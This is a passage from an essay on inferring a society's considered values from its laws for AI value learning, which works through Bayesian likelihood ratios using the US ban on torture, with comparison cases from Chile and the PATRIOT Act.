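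O'Keefe and colleagues say that it matters much more for an agent to obey the law against murder than the law against jaywalking, but they leave the full list of laws to future research. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of laws, jurisdiction and method of interpretation as a decision for designers. Lawyers have rules for ranking laws, such as that a constitution overrides a statute, but these rank laws by legal authority, not by how well they show what a society values. In 1860, for example, the US Constitution's clause on returning people who had escaped slavery outranked every statute in the country.

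### Modeling how people produce evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, sets out a general method for robots to combine different kinds of evidence about what people want. The researchers treat every piece of evidence as a choice, and ask what options the person had, what each option would have meant for the robot's behavior, and how reliably the person picks the better one. When someone switches a robot off, for instance, the options were to stop it or let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person probably thought carrying on was worse.

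The method gives each option a probability that depends on how good it is by the person's own values:

P(choice) = exp(β × value of that choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better of two options. If one option is better by 1 unit, a person picks it 50 percent of the time with a β of 0, 73 percent with a β of 1, and 95 percent with a β of 3.

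This formula can reproduce the theory of costly signals. Suppose a senator who rejects torture values voting for a ban 2 units more than voting against it, while a senator who only wants credit for opposing torture values it 1 unit more. With a β of 1, they vote yes with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, so a yes vote has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

Now suppose the President threatens a veto, and a senator from his party loses 1.5 units by defying him. The probabilities fall to 0.62 and 0.38, and the ratio rises to 1.65. If the 46 Republicans who voted yes in 2005 amounted to two independent judgments of this kind, their combined ratio would be about 2.7.

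In 2022, Gaurav Ghosal, Matthew Zurek, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan found that systems learn better if they estimate β separately for each kind of evidence, and that assuming people are more reliable than they are can badly damage the result. A poll respondent with no reason to think hard should therefore have a lower β than a senator facing a hostile President.

Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied robots' mistakes about which options people had. They found that some of these mistakes do no harm on average, but others can lead a robot to believe the opposite of the truth. In 2005, senators could vote for or against a general ban on cruelty, but that vote did not include the option of banning waterboarding by name. A system that assumed they had rejected that option would misread them.

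In 2025, Yannick Metz and colleagues trained systems on six types of feedback in ten simulated environments and showed that types other than simple comparisons can also work well. But their feedback was simulated, and robots usually learn from people who are trying to teach them. Senators and interrogators were not trying to teach a machine their values, so a designer has to work out what they were trying to do instead.

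### Setting the prior

The model would test whether Americans' considered values still rejected torture after the attacks of 2001. Laws made before the attacks set the prior odds, because they are evidence of whether Americans rejected torture to begin with but cannot show whether people changed their minds afterward. Later votes, polls and conduct raise or lower those odds.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. An observer who starts at even odds could give the four markers these ratios for the ban as it stood before the attacks:

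| Marker | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority approval | 2 | Both parties supported the treaty, but nobody recorded the votes |
| Record of deliberation | 3 | The Senate had the question of emergencies before it and dropped Reagan's higher threshold for pain |
| Survival across governments | 1 | No government had much reason to abandon the ban |
| Enforcement machinery | 1.5 | Congress created a crime that American agents could commit, but prosecutors had not used the law |

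The ratios multiply to 9, which gives a 90 percent probability that Americans rejected torture before the attacks. The observer should then allow for the chance that the attacks changed their minds. If that chance was one in nine, the probability that they still rejected torture afterward is 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1.

### A worked example

The table multiplies those odds by a ratio for each piece of later evidence.

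| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 4 | 80% |
| Senate vote of 2005 | 3 | 12 | 92% |
| Senate vote of 2015 | 2 | 24 | 96% |
| Polls | 0.8 | 19.2 | 95% |
| Covert conduct | 0.6 | 11.52 | 92% |

An observer using these numbers would be 92 percent confident that torture was still contrary to Americans' considered values. Someone could object that the 2015 vote merely repeated the 2005 vote, since John McCain sponsored both measures and some of the same senators voted on them. Without the 2015 vote, the odds are 5.76 to 1, a probability of 85 percent. If the observer also lowers the ratio for polls to 0.5 and the ratio for conduct to 0.1, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1 and the probability to 38 percent.

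The two observers agree about what happened and disagree only about how surprising it was. Most of the gap comes from one number, which we can see if we start from 92 percent and make each change separately.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the 2015 vote | 85% |
| Polls at 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 88% |
| Conduct at 0.1 instead of 0.6 | 66% |
| All three | 38% |

The ratio for conduct depends on how likely a country that rejects torture is to end up with a secret program. Suppose that after an attack like that of 2001, such a country would produce one with probability 0.2, and a country that accepts torture would do so with probability 0.6. Suppose also that officials would hide and deny the program 90 percent of the time in the first country but only half the time in the second, where they would have less to fear from the public. The ratio is then (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

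To reach a ratio of 0.1, the observer has to change both assumptions. The program must have a probability of only 0.06 in a country that rejects torture, and the secrecy must be equally likely in both countries. The second assumption is reasonable, because intelligence agencies also hide lawful operations. The first is hard to defend, because a small group of officials ran the program relying on secret legal advice, and a few frightened officials with similar power could have done the same in many countries where most citizens would object. If the observer accepts only the second assumption, the ratio is 0.33, and the result is 67 percent even with the 2015 vote dropped and the polls at 0.5.

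How much the 2015 vote adds to the evidence from 2005 depends on why senators voted yes each time. Some may have voted yes in 2005 without really rejecting torture, perhaps because the photographs from Abu Ghraib embarrassed them. If that embarrassment had faded by 2015, a Senate of such people would have been much less likely to vote yes again, and the second vote deserves a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the same embarrassment still influenced them, perhaps because of the Senate's study of the CIA, the second vote adds almost nothing. The best reason for counting it is that it went further than the first and bound the CIA to the Army's rules on interrogation.

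The result also depends on which evidence is included. The example leaves out the legal shield that Congress gave interrogators in 2006 and its failure to override President Bush's veto in 2008. If the two together have a ratio of 0.5, including them lowers the result from 92 to 85 percent. Halving any other ratio in the table would have the same effect, because the model multiplies the ratios together. A designer who wanted a particular answer could get it by adding or leaving out a few votes, so the designer should decide what counts as evidence before calculating.

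### What an observer could have known in 2003, 2006 and 2015

The next table uses only the evidence that was public by the end of each year. The first observer uses the ratios that led to 92 percent, and the second uses those that led to 38 percent.

| End of | New evidence | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Polls | 76% | 67% |
| 2006 | The 2005 vote, and Bush's acknowledgment of the program | 85% | 38% |
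| 2015 | The 2015 vote and the Senate's study | 92% | 38% |

In 2003 the observers nearly agreed because neither knew much about the program. They disagreed only once they had to interpret it. By 2015 both knew far more about what the CIA had done, but they disagreed even more than in 2006. More facts will narrow the disagreement only if they bear on the ratios, as evidence of how officials expected the public to react would.

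A value-learning system working inside the government in 2003 would have been in a worse position. It could have known about the secret prisons but not about the Senate's rebuke two years later. Using the first observer's ratios for polls and conduct, it would have been 66 percent confident that Americans rejected torture. Using the second observer's ratios, it would have been only 17 percent confident. It would have got much of its evidence from the officials whose conduct was in question, and it would have been least confident in the ban when those officials were asking for its advice.

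### Testing the weights on Chile and the PATRIOT Act

Good marker weights should also give sensible results for laws whose background we know well. Chile ratified the Convention in 1988 under Augusto Pinochet, whose security forces had tortured thousands of people. Its legislature was then a junta of senior military officers that decided unanimously. The American weights would give the junta 2 for supermajority approval and 1.5 for accepting a duty to prosecute torturers. The result is odds of 3 to 1, or an absurd 75 percent confidence that the regime rejected torture.

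The weights fail because they describe the United States. The junta's officers would have voted together whether or not they opposed torture, so their unanimity has a ratio of 1. The duty to prosecute should also have a ratio of 1, because Pinochet had little to fear from Chile's courts while he held power. Joining the treaty may even count against the regime, because in Vreeland's data, dictatorships that often used torture ratified at about 1.7 times the rate of those that used it occasionally. An observer who first thought the two kinds equally likely would end up giving the milder kind a probability of about 37 percent. Chile's elected governments have since kept the treaty, which is much better evidence about Chileans than anything the junta did.

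The PATRIOT Act also gets 75 percent if we copy the weights, since it had huge majorities and real enforcement. But here we want to know whether Americans had thought through the surveillance powers it created. In a crisis, when everyone reacts to the same event, a large majority gets a weight of about 1.4. Enforcement gets a weight of 1, because it shows that the law was credible but is little evidence of whether people had considered it.

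The missing deliberation has to count against the law. A likelihood ratio of 3 for a good record of deliberation could mean that 90 percent of considered laws have one and 30 percent of other laws do. The likelihood ratio for lacking a good record is then 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. This brings the odds to 0.2, a probability of about 17 percent.

That seems a sensible answer for the autumn of 2001, but later events should have moved it in both directions. Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent in 2006, after a much longer debate. It ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and let several remaining powers lapse in 2020.

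A value-learning system therefore can't use the same weights for every country and law. For each marker, it has to estimate how likely an insincere government in the same position would have been to produce it. That requires knowledge of history and institutions. A language model may have plenty of this knowledge, but scores that depend on it are harder for anyone else to check.

### One society with several values

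Americans disagreed about torture, but the model assumes they had a single view. Even those who supported the ban had different reasons. Some churches thought torture was a sin, while retired officers worried about what would happen to captured American soldiers.

If a value-learning system only has to know which acts people reject, it can use their agreement even when their reasons differ. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same decision in a concrete case for incompatible reasons. A church leader and a general can agree, without settling why, that interrogators must not use electric shocks.

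Disagreement over which acts to ban is more serious. Caputo also discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Everybody agrees that the rule covers cars, but people can argue about bicycles. Similarly, people agree that some acts are torture but dispute others, so it is better to run the model separately for each interrogation method.

| | Electric shocks | Prolonged sleep deprivation |
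|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 6 | 1 |
| 2005 vote | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2015 vote | 2 | 2 |
| Polls | 3 | 0.5 |
| Official conduct | 1 | 0.6 |
| Final odds | 108 | 0.72 |
| Probability that considered values reject it | 99% | 42% |

The prior is higher for electric shocks than for sleep deprivation because the State Department had named shocks as torture in 1988, while the Senate defined mental pain narrowly. The 2005 vote is weak evidence about sleep deprivation, since government lawyers later decided that the ban on cruelty still allowed it. Polls also give opposite results for the two methods. The CIA approved sleep deprivation but not shocks.

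A system that reported a single figure of 92 percent for "torture" would hide this difference and give a misleadingly confident answer to an official who asked about keeping a prisoner awake for a week.

Caputo proposes a way to collect better evidence about disputed borderline cases. A language model would generate concrete examples of how a general principle might apply, and people who had endorsed the principle would say which examples fit their understanding of it. For interrogation, this could show what people mean when they say they oppose torture. But Caputo leaves open how much weight each earlier decision should get relative to the others, so this method also needs a rule for weighing evidence.

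### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. The markers often have a common cause. For example, a treaty the President supports is more likely to get hearings, votes from both parties and a law to carry it out, even if few senators care about its subject. Polls and laws can also overlap, since some people oppose torture because they know it is illegal.

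If this kind of overlap means the four markers contain only half as much information as they appear to, the observer can correct for it by taking the square root of their combined ratio, which lowers it from 9 to 3. Confidence that Americans rejected torture before 2001 then falls from 90 to 75 percent, and the prior after the attacks falls from 80 to 67 percent. With the other ratios unchanged, the final result falls from 92 to 85 percent.

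The size of the discount is a guess, but a designer could estimate it better by studying many laws. If laws that pass with large majorities usually also have long hearings, the system should give less weight to the hearings once it has counted the majority. The designer would still need an independent way to tell which laws people had meant seriously, and historians disagree about that.

### Manufactured markers

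If lawmakers know that a value-learning system gives more weight to laws with certain markers, they will have a reason to produce those markers. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry about tests of whether AI systems obey the law, and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A senator's staff could use a language model to write a hearing's worth of thoughtful objections and replies in an afternoon. A majority party could introduce hopeless bills to repeal its own law, so that the law appeared to have survived several attacks.

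Faking can make a record of deliberation much less informative. If 90 percent of considered laws and 30 percent of other laws have such a record, its ratio is 3. If faking becomes so easy that 80 percent of other laws have one, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

Some markers are much harder to fake. A government can't prosecute its own senior officials, or give up a legal protection they rely on, without exposing them to real consequences. A party can't easily arrange for its opponents to win power and keep its law. A value-learning system should therefore rely more on these markers, and on records from before anyone expected a machine to read them. It should also periodically re-estimate the ratios, because they will fall as faking gets easier.

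Designers could keep the weights secret to make the system harder to game. But one of the main arguments for using law is that the public can see how lawmakers make it, and a system with secret weights would lose that advantage.

AI systems may also help write the laws that other AI systems learn from. Kolt and colleagues describe a circle in which AI systems in effect write the law that governs them. A statute that an AI drafted and few legislators read would be poor evidence of human values, even if it passed unanimously. Its survival could still be useful evidence if people later had to live under it and had a real chance to repeal it.

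### Values that are wrong

Even if a model described a society's values perfectly, those values could still be wrong. In 1860, a system that learned from American laws, elections and conduct would have found strong evidence that voters in much of the country accepted slavery.

Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI system would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. That is surely right, but it means the system needs a standard other than the law of the country it serves. They mention international human rights as one possible source. The Convention is part of that body of law, and its ban on torture protects prisoners whether or not voters in the country holding them approve.

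Defenders of value inference can reply that it is only meant to describe what people value. A system could report that most citizens accept a practice and still refuse to help with it. This is a fair defense, but it leaves the most important decision to whoever tells the system when to refuse.

### The ban as a fixed constraint

Designers could instead treat the ban on torture as a fixed constraint. The system would refuse to help with torture in every case, and no poll, vote or secret program could change that.

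The two approaches behave very differently when officials say the stakes are high. Suppose a system adds up expected benefits and harms. Helping with a harsh interrogation scores −10 if it violates Americans' considered values and +100 if it doesn't, because officials say it will stop a major attack. At 92 percent confidence that it violates those values, the expected score is 0.92 × (−10) + 0.08 × 100 = −1.2, and the system refuses. At 85 percent, the score is +6.5, and it helps. Whether the system helps with the interrogation would then depend on whether someone counts the 2015 vote as an echo.

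A machine's conduct should not depend on such a small difference. A constraint also protects against officials who control the evidence, as they would have in 2003. The argument for a ban without exceptions also applies here, because frightened people see many more emergencies than exist, and a system that relies on their reports would repeat their mistakes.

But a constraint stays in force after the law behind it has stopped reflecting what people value. Agents that strictly followed the law in 2009 would have helped expel openly gay soldiers from the US armed forces, when three-quarters of Americans wanted to let them serve. Designers who turned every law into a rigid rule would also produce the perfect enforcement that people dislike even for traffic laws, so they have to choose which laws to treat this way.

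Procedural markers can help with that choice, and the torture ban is a strong candidate. Its text allows no exception for emergencies, the Senate knew this when it approved the treaty, and later Congresses kept the ban when they had a reason to drop it. The people it protects also can't defend themselves by voting, so a system that simply followed public opinion would be especially dangerous to them.

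Even with a fixed ban, someone has to decide what it covers, and the American ban on torture failed at that step. An agent working for the CIA in August 2002 would have found a Justice Department memo stating that waterboarding was not torture. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent could reject a President's interpretation of the law, since the President has the authority to issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. If it could not, the ban would have stopped the agent only from doing what the memo counted as torture.

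They also consider having an agent predict what a court would decide. They acknowledge that courts may never rule on many laws that bind the executive branch, and the legality of a secret interrogation program was unlikely to reach a judge. An agent that relied entirely on its own reading of the law could protect prisoners from a bad memo, but it could also act on conclusions that no human lawyer would share.

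McNollgast's punishment condition suggests a compromise. The lawyers who wrote the memo expected neither Congress nor the public to read it, so hardly anyone was in a position to punish them for a bad argument. An agent could therefore give little weight to a secret opinion that narrows a public ban, and refuse to act on it until a court or Congress has had the chance to reject it. For disputed methods, such as keeping a prisoner awake, the agent would still need evidence of what people meant the ban to cover. Publicity did lead the Justice Department to withdraw the other August 2002 memo, written for the White House, within weeks of its leak in June 2004, although officials kept the methods.
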